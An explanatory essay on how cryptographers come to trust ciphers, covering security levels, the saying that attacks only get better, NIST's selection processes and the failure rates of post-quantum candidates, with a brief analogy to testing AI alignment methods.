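# Time-to-trust norms in cryptography, the saying that attacks only get better, and what they imply for AI alignment methods

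## What does it mean to trust a cipher, and what counts as breaking it?

Cryptography is the craft of keeping messages secret and proving who sent them. When someone publishes a new cipher, other cryptographers try to defeat it, often for years, and careful engineers leave it out of their products until those attempts have failed. This expectation of a long public trial is a time-to-trust norm. Cryptographers also say that attacks only get better, and they tend to replace weakened schemes before those schemes fail completely. Developers of AI systems face a similar problem of trust but have much less time to solve it.

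### Ciphers, hash functions and signatures

Cryptographers build systems from small standard parts called primitives. The most familiar is the cipher, which uses a secret key to scramble a readable message, the plaintext, into ciphertext. Anyone who holds the same key can unscramble it. The cipher's design is normally public. AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, is the usual choice today.

A hash function takes an input of any length and, without a key, produces a short output of fixed length, a kind of fingerprint. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen fingerprint, or any two inputs with the same fingerprint (a collision).

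A signature scheme uses a pair of keys. The owner signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Software usually signs the fingerprint of a document instead of the whole document, so a weak hash function can ruin a sound signature scheme. Hoffman and Schneier (2005), in *Attacks on Cryptographic Hashes in Internet Protocols*, give the standard example. A cheat prepares two contracts with the same fingerprint, one for $10 and one for $10,000, gets the victim to sign the cheap one, and attaches the signature to the other. It still verifies. (A victim who kept the original has a defence, since two such documents do not share a fingerprint by accident.)

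The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approves the primitives that federal agencies use, after what Barker and Barker (2025) call "an intensive security analysis" in *Recommendation for Key Management*.

### Security levels

A patient attacker can always break AES by trying every key, so the useful question is how patient. Cryptographers count the operations that the best known attack needs, where one operation is roughly one trial of a key, and they write the count in bits. According to NIST's *security strength* glossary entry, a scheme has S bits of strength if breaking it takes about 2^S basic operations. Each extra bit doubles the work. Here is what that means at a speed of one billion operations per second:

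| Operations | One machine | A million such machines |
|---|---|---|
| 2^40 | 18 minutes | a thousandth of a second |
| 2^64 | 585 years | 5 hours |
| 2^80 | 38 million years | 38 years |
| 2^128 | about 10^22 years | about 10^16 years |

The universe is a little over 10^10 years old.

Bitcoin miners have used far more computing power than a million machines would provide. *Too Much Crypto* (Aumasson, 2020) estimates that together they computed about 2^74 hashes to produce one block, which they do every ten minutes. At that rate, 2^80 operations take less than eleven hours, and NIST no longer considers 80 bits enough. The same miners would need about 2^38 years, more than 250 billion, to perform 2^128 operations. John Kelsey of NIST, quoted in the paper, compared the gap between 80 and 128 bits to the gap between a trip to Mars and a trip to Alpha Centauri, and saw no practical difference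 between 192 and 256 bits.

A single number leaves out how much memory an attack needs, which can be enormous, and the fact that a quantum computer would speed up some attacks much more than others. NIST therefore sorts the schemes in its newer standards into five categories, each with a benchmark such as "at least as hard as finding a 128-bit AES key".

### What an attacker can do, and what an attacker gets

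A security level means little without a statement of what the attacker can do. The weakest attacker sees only ciphertext. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker picks messages, gets the owner of the key to encrypt them, and studies the results. Someone who can upload files to a service that encrypts its storage, and can then look at the stored bytes, is in roughly this position. A chosen-ciphertext attacker can also get ciphertexts decrypted, except the one they are trying to break. Cryptographers assume strong attackers because a cipher that resists them will also resist weaker ones.

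Attacks also differ in what they achieve. The weakest result is a distinguisher. Given a sealed box that contains either the cipher with an unknown key or a purely random scrambler, a distinguisher guesses which it is with better odds than a coin toss. This doesn't decrypt any messages, but it reveals a pattern where there should be none, and that pattern can lead to a worse attack. Reading a particular message or forging a signature is much more serious. Key recovery is the most serious, because it gives the attacker everything the key protects.

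Cryptographers use the word "broken" for all of this, though it fits poorly. Aumasson imagines an attack on AES that needs 2^100 chosen messages and 2^80 operations to tell AES from a random scrambler 50.1% of the time. Academic cryptographers would agree that AES was broken, even though nobody could ever carry out the attack and it would expose no secret if they did.

To avoid this confusion, Aumasson proposed four labels. "Analyzed" means that an attack exploits some internal structure but does no better than trying every key. "Attacked" means that an attack does better on paper but is physically infeasible, such as one that takes 2^220 operations against a 256-bit cipher. "Wounded" means that an attack takes around 2^100 operations, close enough that improvements might one day make it feasible. He reserves "broken" for practical breaks, which someone could run now or soon, at around 2^80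 operations. Attacked and wounded primitives are only partially broken, because the attack beats the designers' claim but nobody can use it yet.

The line between the two depends on money as much as on mathematics. Hoffman and Schneier call an attack impractical if it costs trillions of dollars and takes decades, and possibly very practical if it costs a few thousand dollars and takes a few weeks. Some real breaks need far less than that. Schneier (2015), in *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography*, passed on details of an attack on a home-made scheme for smart electricity grids. The attack recovered the key with four queries and about 2^25 simple operations, which would take three hundredths of a second at the speed in the table.

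### Rounds

AES repeats a fairly simple scrambling step called a round. The full cipher has 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on the length of the key. A single round leaves plenty of patterns, and each further round obscures those that remain. But each round takes time to compute, so designers can't keep adding more.

Cryptanalysts, who study how to defeat these schemes, make use of the repetition. When they cannot break the full cipher, they try a version with fewer rounds. This is called a reduced-round attack. The work required rises steeply with each added round. By Aumasson's figures, breaking five rounds of AES takes about 2^16.5 operations, which is under a millisecond at the table's speed. Six rounds take 2^44, or about five hours. The best attack on seven rounds of the 128-bit version takes 2^99 operations and 2^100 bytes of storage. All the hard drives shipped in 2016 held about 2^72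 bytes between them.

There is an attack on all ten rounds that needs roughly 2^126 operations, compared with 2^128 for trying every key, but Aumasson judges that in practice it would take more work. The rounds that serious attacks can't reach are the cipher's security margin, and cryptographers disagree about how many are needed.

### Why a proof does not settle it

It would be much simpler to prove a cipher secure. The one-time pad, an old method, has such a proof, but it needs a fresh random key as long as the message, so hardly anyone uses it. For public-key schemes, which let strangers encrypt to someone or check a signature without first sharing a secret, Koblitz and Menezes (2010) point out in *Intractable Problems in Cryptography* that an unconditional proof would also settle P versus NP, the most famous question in computer science. It asks whether a computer that can quickly check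 a solution to a problem, such as a finished Sudoku, can always find one quickly too. Most computer scientists think it cannot. AI systems proved a string of celebrated conjectures in the autumn of 2026, but Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that this question was still open at the end of November. An answer might not help much, because even if some problems are harder to solve than to check, the particular problems that encryption relies on could still have a shortcut.

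What cryptographers can offer is a reduction, an argument that breaking the scheme is at least as hard as solving some well-known problem. Koblitz and Menezes work through a simple case, a basic form of ElGamal encryption. It uses points on a curve, which one can add and subtract like numbers. Everyone knows a starting point P. Alice picks a secret number x and publishes Q = xP, meaning P added to itself x times. Going from x to Q is easy, and going back seems to be very hard. To send her a message M, itself a point, Bob picks a random number y and sends two things:

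R = yP and C = M + yQ.

Alice computes xR, which equals yQ, and subtracts it from C to get M. An eavesdropper who has only P, Q and R would need to find the point xyP, which is the Diffie-Hellman problem.

Now suppose someone had a machine that could decrypt any such message. They could use it to solve the Diffie-Hellman problem by picking a random point T and giving the machine the fake ciphertext (R, T). The machine would decrypt this to T − xyP, and subtracting that from T leaves xyP. So if Diffie-Hellman is hard, decrypting these messages is hard too.

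The argument is correct, but it has two limitations. First, it assumes that Diffie-Hellman is hard, which nobody has proved; people have only failed to find a fast method. Second, the theorem covers only one kind of attack. Koblitz and Menezes describe another, in which Cynthia has intercepted Bob's encrypted bid for a job, (R, C), and wants to read it. She adds a random point T to C and sends the altered ciphertext to Alice, claiming that it is an old message of hers that she has lost. Alice's computer has not received this ciphertext before, so it decrypts it, and Alice sends back M + T. Cynthia subtracts T to get the bid, M, without having to solve Diffie-Hellman. Cryptographers have since designed versions of ElGamal with proofs of security against this attack, but those proofs rely on assumptions of their own.

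Security assumptions sometimes fail. SIKE, a scheme meant to resist quantum computers, had passed NIST's early tests when researchers found an attack in 2022 that took about an hour of computing, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*. Aumasson mentions a family of elliptic curves whose security dropped from 128 bits to 59. The million machines in the table would take about ten minutes to perform 2^59 operations.

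No reduction ties the security of AES or the common hash functions to a famous hard problem, so nobody can rule out a much better attack.

### Failed attacks as evidence

The remaining evidence for a scheme's security is the record of people who tried to break it and could not. Financial Cryptography's *Hubristic Cryptography* (2004) quotes a textbook's "Fundamental Tenet of Cryptography", which says roughly that if lots of smart people have failed to solve a problem, nobody is likely to solve it soon. The inference is logically weak, and its strength as evidence depends entirely on who tried and how hard.

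A designer's failure to break their own cipher is almost no evidence that it is secure. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier has argued for decades that anybody can create a cipher that he himself cannot break, and that the only way to show that others can't break it is "years of analysis by the best cryptographers around". *Schneier's Law* traces the idea to Charles Babbage, who remarked in 1864 that even slightly informed people firmly believe they can invent an unbreakable cipher. A reader's comment below the post quotes Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, on a scheme he devised as a student and thought brilliant, then found years later in a textbook as a homework exercise in easy codebreaking.

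A quick look by an expert is not worth much more. Schneier's *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* describes a client with no training who insisted on designing his own algorithm. Schneier's company broke it in a day. The client fixed it, and the company broke it again in two days. If the second version had lasted a week, that would have shown only that one firm couldn't break it in that time.

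A lack of published attacks is harder to interpret than a record of failed ones, because the cipher may be superb or nobody may have tried to break it. Aumasson notes that some candidates dropped out of public design contests partly because too few people had analysed them. Successful attackers may also keep quiet. On December 2, 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the public record had been missing some successful attacks.

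AI developers face a similar difficulty. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time, and an alignment method is a technique, such as a way of training, meant to make such a system act as its developers intend. No alignment method has been proven to work on a frontier model in every situation the model will meet. Developers test the model, fix any bad behaviour they find and test again, then have to decide how much it means that the last round of tests found nothing serious. Schneier's client was in a similar position after his first repair. Basu and Sabin report that some prominent researchers, including people inside the leading companies, now doubt whether certain future models should be released to the public or even used within the company.

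## Where does the saying that attacks only get better come from, and how far is it true?

The record of failed attacks on a cipher covers only the past. Cryptographers have a saying about the future: "Attacks always get better; they never get worse."

### A saying from inside the NSA

People usually attribute the saying to the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government. The printed evidence for this comes from one person, Bruce Schneier. In *Cryptanalysis of SHA-1* (February 2005), written just after three Chinese cryptographers had found a weakness in the hash function SHA-1, he called it "an old saying inside the NSA". His post reuses parts of an article from the previous September, so the line may be a few months older. In *New Cryptanalytic Results Against SHA-1* (August 2005), he more carefully called it a saying "I've heard comes from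 inside the NSA".

In November the same words appeared in Hoffman and Schneier's memo on hash functions, RFC 4270, part of the series in which internet engineers publish their standards and advice. The two disagreed about whether everyone should start leaving SHA-1 at once, and the saying was part of Schneier's case for doing so. Hoffman thought that nobody had shown any real-world harm from the attacks, and that it was too early to know which replacement would last. In their draft revision of April 2013, they presented the saying as their joint view. A few months later Schneier (2013), in *How Advanced Is the NSA's Cryptanalysis*, phrased it as "Cryptanalysis always gets better. It never gets worse."

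Schneier does not say in any of these texts who at the agency said it, or when. The saying may well be old, but he had printed much the same thought by September 2002 without mentioning the NSA. Of a new attack on AES, Schneier (2002) wrote in his newsletter, "If the attack really works, it can only get better."

### What it claims

"They never get worse" is close to a point of logic. Once someone has published a correct attack, nobody can take it back. The cost of the best known attack is the lowest cost on a list:

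C(t) = the minimum of cost(a), over all valid attacks a known at time t.

A new attack can lower the minimum effort known to break a scheme but can't raise it. "They always get better" is a prediction that doesn't follow from this, because new attacks can appear for decades without any of them improving on the best one.

Even the logical half needs some care, because an attack has more than one cost. Aumasson collected these figures for attacks on seven rounds of AES:

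| Year | Operations | Data | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2^155 | 2^36 | 2^32 |
| 2013 | 2^99 | 2^97 | 2^100 |
| 2018 | 2^146 | 2^26 | 2^40 |

The attacks from 2000 and 2018 matter only against the longer keys, since trying every 128-bit key takes only 2^128 operations. The 2013 attack takes much less work but needs an impractical amount of data and memory. The 2018 attack takes far more work but needs only 2^26 messages, which an attacker might be able to collect. Which attack is better depends on whether the attacker is more limited in computing power or in data and memory.

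### Why attacks get cheaper

Some of the improvement comes from cheaper computers rather than better cryptanalysis. In their 2013 draft, Hoffman and Schneier estimated the cost of an attack on SHA-1 that takes 2^60 operations, or about 2^70 processor cycles. A rented server cost about $350 a year and ran 2^61 cycles a year, and they assumed that its speed would double every two years. On those assumptions, the same attack would cost $86,000 in 2015 and $43,000 in 2017.

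The attack still takes 2^60 operations, so the security level in bits does not change. The threshold between a partial break and a practical one rises, but slowly. If it doubles every two years, a threshold of 2^80 operations today would take 96 years to reach 2^128.

The other causes do lower the count. Cryptanalysts refine existing attacks by removing wasted work, which is how the estimate for SHA-1 fell from 2^69 to 2^63 between Schneier's two posts of 2005. He expected it to fall further once somebody tried to implement the attack in working software, which tends to expose hidden problems as well as savings.

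Much more rarely, someone finds a new technique, and then past progress is a poor guide to what comes next. Two problems from public-key cryptography show the difference between refining a technique and finding a new one.

### Lattice sieving

A lattice is a regular grid of points, and cryptographers use lattices with hundreds of dimensions. The shortest vector problem is to find the lattice point closest to the origin, other than the origin itself. You can see the answer when a lattice is drawn on paper, but nobody knows a fast way to find it in 400 dimensions, and many of the schemes meant to resist quantum computers depend on that difficulty. Doulgerakis and Laarhoven (2026) note in *Smooth Sailing through Spherical Shells* that the designers of these standards choose the lattice sizes by estimating the computing resources needed for one attack, lattice sieving.

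The attacker starts with a huge list of long vectors, which are arrows from the origin to points of the lattice. The difference between two of these vectors is always another lattice vector, and if the two point in nearly the same direction, the difference is shorter than either. So the attacker looks for pairs that nearly line up, keeps their differences, and repeats the process with these shorter vectors until they are as short as they can be.

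In n dimensions the list needs about (4/3)^(n/2) vectors, or 2^(0.2075n). In 2008 Phong Nguyen and Thomas Vidick analysed a version that compares every vector with every other, so the work is the square of the list's length, or 2^(0.415n). In 2016 Anja Becker, Léo Ducas, Nicolas Gama and Thijs Laarhoven first sorted the vectors by direction and compared only those in the same group, which reduced the work to (3/2)^(n/2), or 2^(0.2925n).

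In dimension 400, the 2008 method takes 2^166 operations and the 2016 method takes 2^117, which is more than 500 trillion times fewer. These figures are rough because both formulas leave out smaller factors. Both methods store about 2^83 vectors, so memory use hasn't improved.

The exponent has not improved since then. In September 2026, Doulgerakis and Laarhoven still credited the 2016 paper with the best figure, and a table in *Gaussian Difference Dynamics* (Gao, Han and Hu, 2026), published that November, lists nothing better.

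A related exponent did fall, and quickly. The 0.2925 relies on assumptions about how the vectors spread out, which experiments support but nobody had proved. Other researchers look for methods with a guaranteed running time on every lattice. Their best exponent stood at 1 from 2015 until August 3, 2026, when Gao, Feng and Hu (2026) submitted a method with an exponent of 0.7314 in *Solving the Shortest Vector Problem*. *Finding a Shortest Vector and More* (Hhan, 2026) lowered it to 0.5 in September, and Gao and colleagues, with some help from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, reached 0.4130 in November. In dimension 400, the guaranteed running time fell from 2^400 to 2^165 within four months.

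None of this helped attackers, because the unproved method already took 2^117. Doulgerakis and Laarhoven also proved the 0.292 figure for random lattices, which makes the old estimate more certain but no lower.

Attacks on lattice schemes have kept improving through those smaller factors, which the exponent leaves out. In *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on the cr.yp.to blog, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein recalls a 2010 proposal to use lattices of dimension 256, which supposedly took about 2^150 operations to break. A long series of papers each removed a few bits of security, and together they left the scheme far below its claimed strength. He lists further speedups from October 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, and asks when the improvements will stop.

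### Discrete logarithms in 2013

Most of the improvement in attacks on the other problem, the discrete logarithm problem in finite fields, came from one idea. A finite field is a finite set of elements that you can add, subtract, multiply and divide much like ordinary numbers. Mathematicians say a field has small characteristic if it is built up from arithmetic modulo a small prime such as 2 or 3. Given two elements g and h, where h is the product of x copies of g, the discrete logarithm problem is to find x. It is the same kind of problem as recovering Alice's secret number from her public point on a curve.

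The standard attack treats the elements of the field as polynomials. The attacker picks a set of small polynomials and looks for equations in which one product of them equals another. Each equation links the logarithms of the polynomials in it. With enough equations, the attacker can solve for all of those logarithms, and then has to break the target h into small polynomials. Finding the equations used to be the slow part, because a random polynomial rarely factors into small pieces, so the attacker had to try a great many.

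Early in 2013, Antoine Joux and, independently, a group around Robert Granger found a way to get these equations with almost no computation. Over a field with q elements, the polynomial X^q − X factors completely into terms of the form X − a, one for each element a. By replacing X with other simple expressions in this identity, an attacker gets many equations with one side already factored.

The cost for a field of n bits had been about 2^(n^(1/3)) since the 1980s, ignoring constants and smaller terms in the exponent. In February Joux reduced it to 2^(n^(1/4)). In June Razvan Barbulescu, Pierrick Gaudry, Joux and Emmanuel Thomé described a method whose cost grows only as about n^(log n), which is far less for large n. Joux also solved the problem in practice, in a field of 1,778 bits in February and in one of 6,168 bits in May.

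The elliptic curves whose security dropped from 128 bits to 59 were among the systems affected, because an attacker can move the problem from such a curve into a field of small characteristic. The first analysis of the new methods found that they made no difference to the curve that later fell to 59 bits. Reaching that figure took another year of refinement, so the drop depended on both a new technique and ordinary improvements to it.

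Fields built on a single large prime, which are much more common in practice, were unaffected because the trick does not work on them. But nobody could have predicted the events of 2013 from the trend. The exponent had barely changed for almost thirty years, whereas the exponent for lattice sieving has been flat for only ten.

### Costs that stall

An attack can also keep improving and remain impractical. ChaCha is a widely used cipher with 20 rounds. By Aumasson's figures, the best attack on a seven-round version took 2^248 operations in 2008 and 2^238 in 2016, an improvement of about a thousandfold. At that pace, the attack would need about another 126 years to reach 2^80 operations, and it would still apply to only seven of the 20 rounds.

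The work needed to attack five rounds of AES fell from 2^45 in 1998 to 2^16 in 2019. For six rounds it fell from 2^72 to 2^44 within two years, and the later attack in Aumasson's list uses less data but takes more work. Even DES, the American standard from the 1970s, has held up surprisingly well apart from its short key. In 2013 Schneier put the best attack on it at 2^39 operations, but that attack needs 70 terabytes of known messages encrypted with the same key.

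Aumasson quotes the saying on one of his slides. In his reading, computing inevitably gets cheaper, new techniques rarely bring major improvements, and most other improvements are incremental. He describes even the SHA-1 collisions as the result of a series of small improvements to a 2004 attack. Cryptanalysts have written thousands of papers on ciphers and hash functions, mostly using variants of two techniques, and he thinks the results have stagnated. He concedes that better attacks may exist, but says the evidence suggests that nobody will find them.

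His evidence is good for the primitives he discusses, such as AES and ChaCha, which people have studied for about twenty years, but it is weaker elsewhere. Public-key schemes have more mathematical structure for an attacker to use, and Schneier points out that no theory limits how powerful the tricks against them can be. Bernstein's example also shows how much damage many incremental improvements can do together. The stagnation may also be partly due to a shortage of cryptanalysts. Schneier (2026) noted that in July an Anthropic model found new attacks on reduced-round AES.

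Schneier doesn't take the saying to mean that every attack eventually becomes practical. In March 2025 he repeated it after researchers used graphics cards to speed up the search for keys in several older ciphers, by a factor of more than 15 in one case. He added that none of these attacks was practical yet, "and they might never be".

An attack can improve in theory and still be useless against the schemes people use. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. As the problems get larger, the computation it needs grows much more slowly than that of earlier methods. Against the current US standards, however, it needs vastly more computation than the older attacks, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers.

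### Attacks that turn out to be wrong

Some of the listed attacks don't work, although the argument about the list assumes they all do. One example is the attack that prompted Schneier's 2002 remark. In *Cryptanalysis of Block Ciphers*, Courtois and Pieprzyk (2002) proposed writing a whole cipher as a system of quadratic equations, treating every product of two unknowns as a new unknown, and solving the much larger linear system that results. Combined with other researchers' work, this method, which they called XSL, seemed to break AES in about 2^100 operations.

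Nobody can run 2^100 operations to see whether such an attack works. It can be tried on smaller ciphers, but it may not scale up as predicted. Schneier doubted that anyone would find out in his lifetime, and worried that the number of operations needed might drop to 2^80. Courtois and Pieprzyk wrote that they had seen no serious argument against their method. But the attack never got better. In its current form, it takes at least as much effort as trying every key, according to the encyclopedia article *XSL attack*.

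In 2009 three cryptographers announced that they could find collisions in SHA-1 with 2^52 operations. They withdrew the paper after finding an error in their estimate, and four years later Hoffman and Schneier were still using an estimate of 2^60. In April 2024 Yilei Chen posted a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems that, if correct, would have cast doubt on lattice cryptography in general. Within eight days Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had independently found an error in one of its steps, which Chen could not repair.

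It happened again in August 2026, when a preprint by an author named Simon claimed a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which is closely connected to lattices. The claim "made everyone freak out for about a week", according to the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever (2026). Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry then produced a computer-checked proof that the algorithm is slow. By the measure Bernstein (2026) quoted, the computation it needs divided by its chance of success is at least 2^(n/9), which grows exponentially. The blogger fprox added "update: No!" to the title of the post *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*

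So cryptographers' estimate of the work needed for an attack can go up as well as down. They should check a dramatic new attack for days or weeks before accepting it, and for longer if it takes too much computation to run.

### A ceiling on security

A narrower version of the saying is true. The number of operations required by the best valid published attack never rises, and it may fall at any time by an amount that nobody can predict. That number is therefore an upper bound on a scheme's security. For AES with a 128-bit key, the bound is about 2^126 operations, and the true minimum may be far lower.

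An attacker with secret methods may already be able to break a cipher with less work than the best published attack requires. In the 1970s the NSA knew a technique called differential cryptanalysis, which compares how pairs of slightly different messages pass through a cipher. Schneier writes that academic cryptographers caught up in the early 1990s, and that the technique broke a variety of ciphers they had all thought secure.

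## How long do new schemes wait for trust, and how many fail meanwhile?

Before NIST adopts a new primitive, it invites everyone to attack the candidates. It chose AES this way, and later a hash function and a set of post-quantum schemes, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Selection takes years, and many candidates fail during that time.

### How a selection process works

NIST's latest call, for more post-quantum signature schemes, is a typical example. NIST wanted variety because two of the three signature schemes it had already picked depend on lattices. According to *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2024), NIST announced in July 2022 that a call was coming and published it that September, with entry rules and judging criteria. It had received 50 packages by the deadline of June 1, 2023.

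At this stage, NIST checked only whether the submissions were complete, not whether they were secure, and accepted 40 of them. Each team had to supply a written specification, working code, test values for checking other people's code, and statements about patents.

NIST then posted the entries online for anyone to attack. When an attack succeeds, the designers can give up or repair the scheme. In 2018 Itai Dinur and Niv Nadler attacked Picnic, a signature scheme in NIST's earlier post-quantum project. They showed that an attacker with 2^57 signatures could recover a key in 2^64 operations. The designers repaired the scheme, and NIST took the new version into the next round.

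NIST drops some candidates at the end of each round, judging them first on security, then on speed and size, then on qualities such as simplicity. It kept a few designs partly for their "uniqueness and elegance". Fourteen signature schemes got through the first round in October 2024, and nine through the second in May 2026. According to NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), the third round should last about two years.

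Four of the nine are multivariate schemes, which rely on systems of quadratic equations with many unknowns. Heiser's *Thoughts about Cloudflare's "State of the post-quantum internet in 2025"* (2025) called a recent attack that affected three of them "alarming", and NIST is unlikely to standardise any of the four without a further round. Another of the nine, HAWK, is already out of contention after an Anthropic model helped find a flaw in it (Ars Technica, *Mythos attack on 3rd-round PQC algorithm candidate puts it out of commission*, 2026).

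After choosing a scheme, NIST still has to write a draft standard, ask for comments and publish the final text. In March 2025 it chose HQC, a scheme that lets two computers agree on a secret key. NIST allowed about a year for the draft and 90 days for comments, with the final standard due in 2027. The signature scheme Falcon, which NIST chose in July 2022, has taken longer. More than three years later, Perlner's *FIPS 206 Status Update* described the draft as "basically written, awaiting approval". The software company wolfSSL later reported in *wolfCrypt Now Supports Native Falcon anticipating FN-DSA Standardization* that NIST had still not published the draft.

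The candidate numbers and durations for the first three processes below come from Bernstein (2024), in *Cryptographic competitions*.

| Process | Candidates in each phase | From deadline to choice | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 15, 5, then 1 chosen | 28 months | Standard since 2001 |
| SHA-3, a hash function | 51, 14, 5, then 1 chosen | 48 months | Standard since 2015 |
| Post-quantum project | 69, 26, 15, then 4 chosen | 55 months | Three standards since August 2024; Falcon and HQC not final |
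| Additional signatures | 40, 14, 9 | 42 months so far | Third round, expected to end around 2028 |

The preparation took another 17 to 21 months in each of the first three cases, from NIST's announcement to the deadline for entries. NIST (2024) published the first three post-quantum standards on August 13 of that year, nearly seven years after the designers had submitted the schemes.

### How many post-quantum candidates failed

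*Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) checks the 69 first-round entries in NIST's post-quantum project for attacks known by November 1, 2023. Bernstein was not a neutral observer, since he had helped design some of the entries and break others, and he has persistently criticized how NIST ran the project.

Bernstein counted an entry as broken if its smallest version was known to be easier to break than AES with a 128-bit key, the lowest security level NIST allowed. NIST estimated that breaking AES at that key size takes about 2^143 elementary steps, since trying a single key takes thousands of them. Bernstein's definition therefore includes partial breaks as well as practical ones.

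The definition is lenient in other ways. When the literature left it unclear whether an attack needed little enough computation to qualify, he counted the scheme as unbroken. He left out attacks on software, such as those that measure how long a computer takes to decrypt. He also judged each entry as the designers first submitted it, so an attack on a later version did not count.

| Group | Entries | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
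|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round entries | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of round 1 | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Chosen by NIST for round 2 | 28 | 10 | 36% |

(NIST officially had 26 candidates in round 2. Some teams had merged their entries, and Bernstein counted the originals separately. He left out two candidates, including the repaired Picnic, because he considered them new schemes.)

For 20 of the 33 entries, the attacks were fast enough to carry out in practice. Ward Beullens and Simon Blackburn could forge signatures in the scheme WalnutDSA in under a second. In another scheme, SRTPI, an eavesdropper could decrypt messages faster than the intended recipient. At the other extreme, EMBLEM missed the AES benchmark by only 7 bits, and nobody could carry out that attack.

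Bernstein compared these results with the failure rate an optimist might expect, at most 10%. If each of NIST's 28 choices had a 10% chance of failing, the chance of ten or more failures would be about 1 in 4,000.

### Why NIST's choices did worse

The entries that NIST chose for round 2 failed more often than the ones it passed over. Of the 48 that survived round 1, NIST kept 28, and 10 of those later failed. Only 2 of the other 20 failed. Bernstein calculated that choosing 28 entries at random had less than a 1% chance of doing this badly.

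But the calculation assumes that the schemes failed independently, and he acknowledges that they did not. Four of the ten failures used closely related error-correcting codes, and a single paper broke all four in 2020. Another two came from one team, and the same attack broke both. That leaves about six separate failures, too few to show that NIST tended to pick schemes that would fail.

Bernstein suggests that NIST may have cared more about speed than security. Faster schemes may be weaker on average, for the same reason that short keys are both faster to use and easier to break. His suggestion about NIST's priorities is hard to check because NIST did not publish how much weight it gave to each criterion.

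He also suggests that cryptanalysts pay more attention to schemes that might become standards, so they may have missed weaknesses in the schemes that NIST rejected. If six more of the rejected schemes were broken and none of the chosen ones were, NIST's choices would have the better record. But several rejected schemes closely resembled chosen ones, and attacks on one often worked on the other. Both explanations could be partly right.

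Either way, the count covers only an early stage of the selection. The four schemes NIST chose in 2022 were unbroken in November 2023, and so was HQC. The later rounds gave cryptanalysts time to find some bad candidates before NIST could standardise them.

The count may also be too low. Twelve of NIST's 28 choices depend on lattices, and in 2023 it was so uncertain how much computation lattice attacks need that Bernstein could not rule out that many more entries had already fallen below the AES benchmark.

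None of the attacks he counted was a quantum attack, even though the project was meant to find schemes that resist quantum computers. NIST's rules may have discouraged people from looking for one. Finding a 128-bit AES key takes about 2^128 ordinary operations or 2^64 quantum ones, and for almost all the entries, the best known attacks came closer to beating the ordinary figure than the quantum one, so a cryptanalyst who wanted to break an entry had a better chance with an ordinary attack.

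In his June 2026 post on the cr.yp.to blog, Bernstein described problems that his 2023 definition leaves out, though he gave no new total. FrodoKEM, supposedly the most cautious of the lattice schemes, failed to meet one of its security claims. An attacker with 2^40 ciphertexts could decrypt one of them with a large computation that is feasible today. The designers replaced the vulnerable version, but it still counts as unbroken under the 2023 definition.

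### Schemes that failed late

Some schemes survive for many years before anyone breaks them. An early example is the knapsack scheme, one of the first public-key encryption schemes, which Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published in 1978. It is based on the puzzle of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. This is very hard when the list is long and the numbers are arbitrary.

Finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total is easy if each number is larger than all the earlier ones put together, as in 2, 3, 7, 14, 30. Suppose the total is 23. The 30 is too big, and the numbers below 14 only add up to 12, so 14 must be included. That leaves 9, which has to be 7 and 2.

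Alice keeps an easy list like this secret and publishes a disguised version. She might multiply each number by 17 and keep the remainder after dividing by 61, which gives 34, 51, 58, 55, 22. To send her the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, Bob adds the first, third and fourth numbers and sends 147. Alice multiplies this by 18, which undoes the multiplication by 17, and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 61. She gets 23 and solves the easy puzzle. An eavesdropper has only the disguised list, which looks arbitrary.

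In 1982 Adi Shamir found a fast way to remove the disguise. The puzzle remains hard for arbitrary lists, but Alice's list had a pattern that the multiplication did not hide well enough.

Rainbow, a multivariate signature scheme, lasted much longer. Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt proposed it in 2005. The public key is a set of quadratic equations, and a signature is a solution to them. The key's owner can find solutions because she built the equations in layers and knows how to solve them one layer at a time. Rainbow was a finalist in NIST's project when Beullens broke it in early 2022. His attack found the secret key at the lowest security level in an average of 53 hours on an ordinary laptop.

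SIKE was broken a few months later. It grew out of SIDH, a scheme that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. Cloudflare and Google had tried SIKE in a large experiment, and one paper had advertised it as "a decade unscathed". In July 2022 NIST kept it for a fourth round, calling it attractive because its keys and ciphertexts were small. Within weeks Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it, and Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale independently found an attack. Castryck and Decru's program at first took about an hour on a single processor core to break the smallest version, and they later cut that to ten minutes. By 2023 an improved attack broke the largest version in 11 seconds.

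The attack used information that SIKE's users had always published. In SIKE, Alice and Bob start from the same public elliptic curve, and each takes a secret walk from it to another curve. Each step is an isogeny, a map from one curve to the next that preserves the addition of points. An attacker who sees only the curves at the two ends has no known fast way to find the walk between them.

But Alice and Bob also need to arrive at a shared curve, so each publishes where their secret walk sends certain agreed points. Castryck and Decru used those points to recover the walk a few steps at a time. They guessed the first few steps and used the published points to build a two-dimensional object out of pairs of curves. By a theorem Ernst Kani proved in 1997, this object splits into two separate curves if the guess is right, which almost never happens if the guess is wrong. Once they had the first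 steps, they did the same for the next few.

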